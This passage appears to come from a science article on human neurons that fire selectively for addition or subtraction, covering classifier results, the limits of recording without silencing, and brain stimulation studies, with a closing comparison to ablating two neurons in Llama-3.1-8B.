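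The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish addition from subtraction using the combined activity of neurons in one region. The hippocampus classifier, trained on words and tested on signs and the reverse, was right for 73% of additions and 69% of subtractions, compared with 50% for guessing. The activity therefore at least partly reflects the operation itself, not just the appearance of a plus sign.

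This is good evidence that some human neurons fire selectively for an arithmetic operation in more than one notation. But the researchers recorded the neurons without removing or silencing them, so the results don't show that anyone needs these cells to calculate. The share of neurons selective for the operation was highest before the second number appeared, and fell to chance once it did. Many of these cells may therefore hold the instruction in memory while other parts of the brain calculate, although the combined activity in the hippocampus continued to distinguish the operations until the end of the task.

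Kutter and colleagues acknowledge that some of the neurons might also encode untested rules. They think most are specific to arithmetic, because similar neurons in monkeys respond mainly to rules about quantities. They also call for experiments that disturb the neurons' activity, which would be closer to an ablation.

Such experiments exist for whole regions of the brain. Kutter and colleagues cite studies in which electrical stimulation of parietal and frontal areas briefly stopped patients from counting or calculating. *Probing Our Built-in Calculator* (Fresnoza and Ischebeck, 2024) reviewed 37 studies that stimulated the brain from outside the skull. The results broadly supported a role for the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, in tasks such as subtraction. They were much more mixed on whether the left angular gyrus, a nearby region, retrieves memorised multiplication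 facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, researchers can switch off exactly two neurons, which makes the model less certain whether a sum is odd or even.
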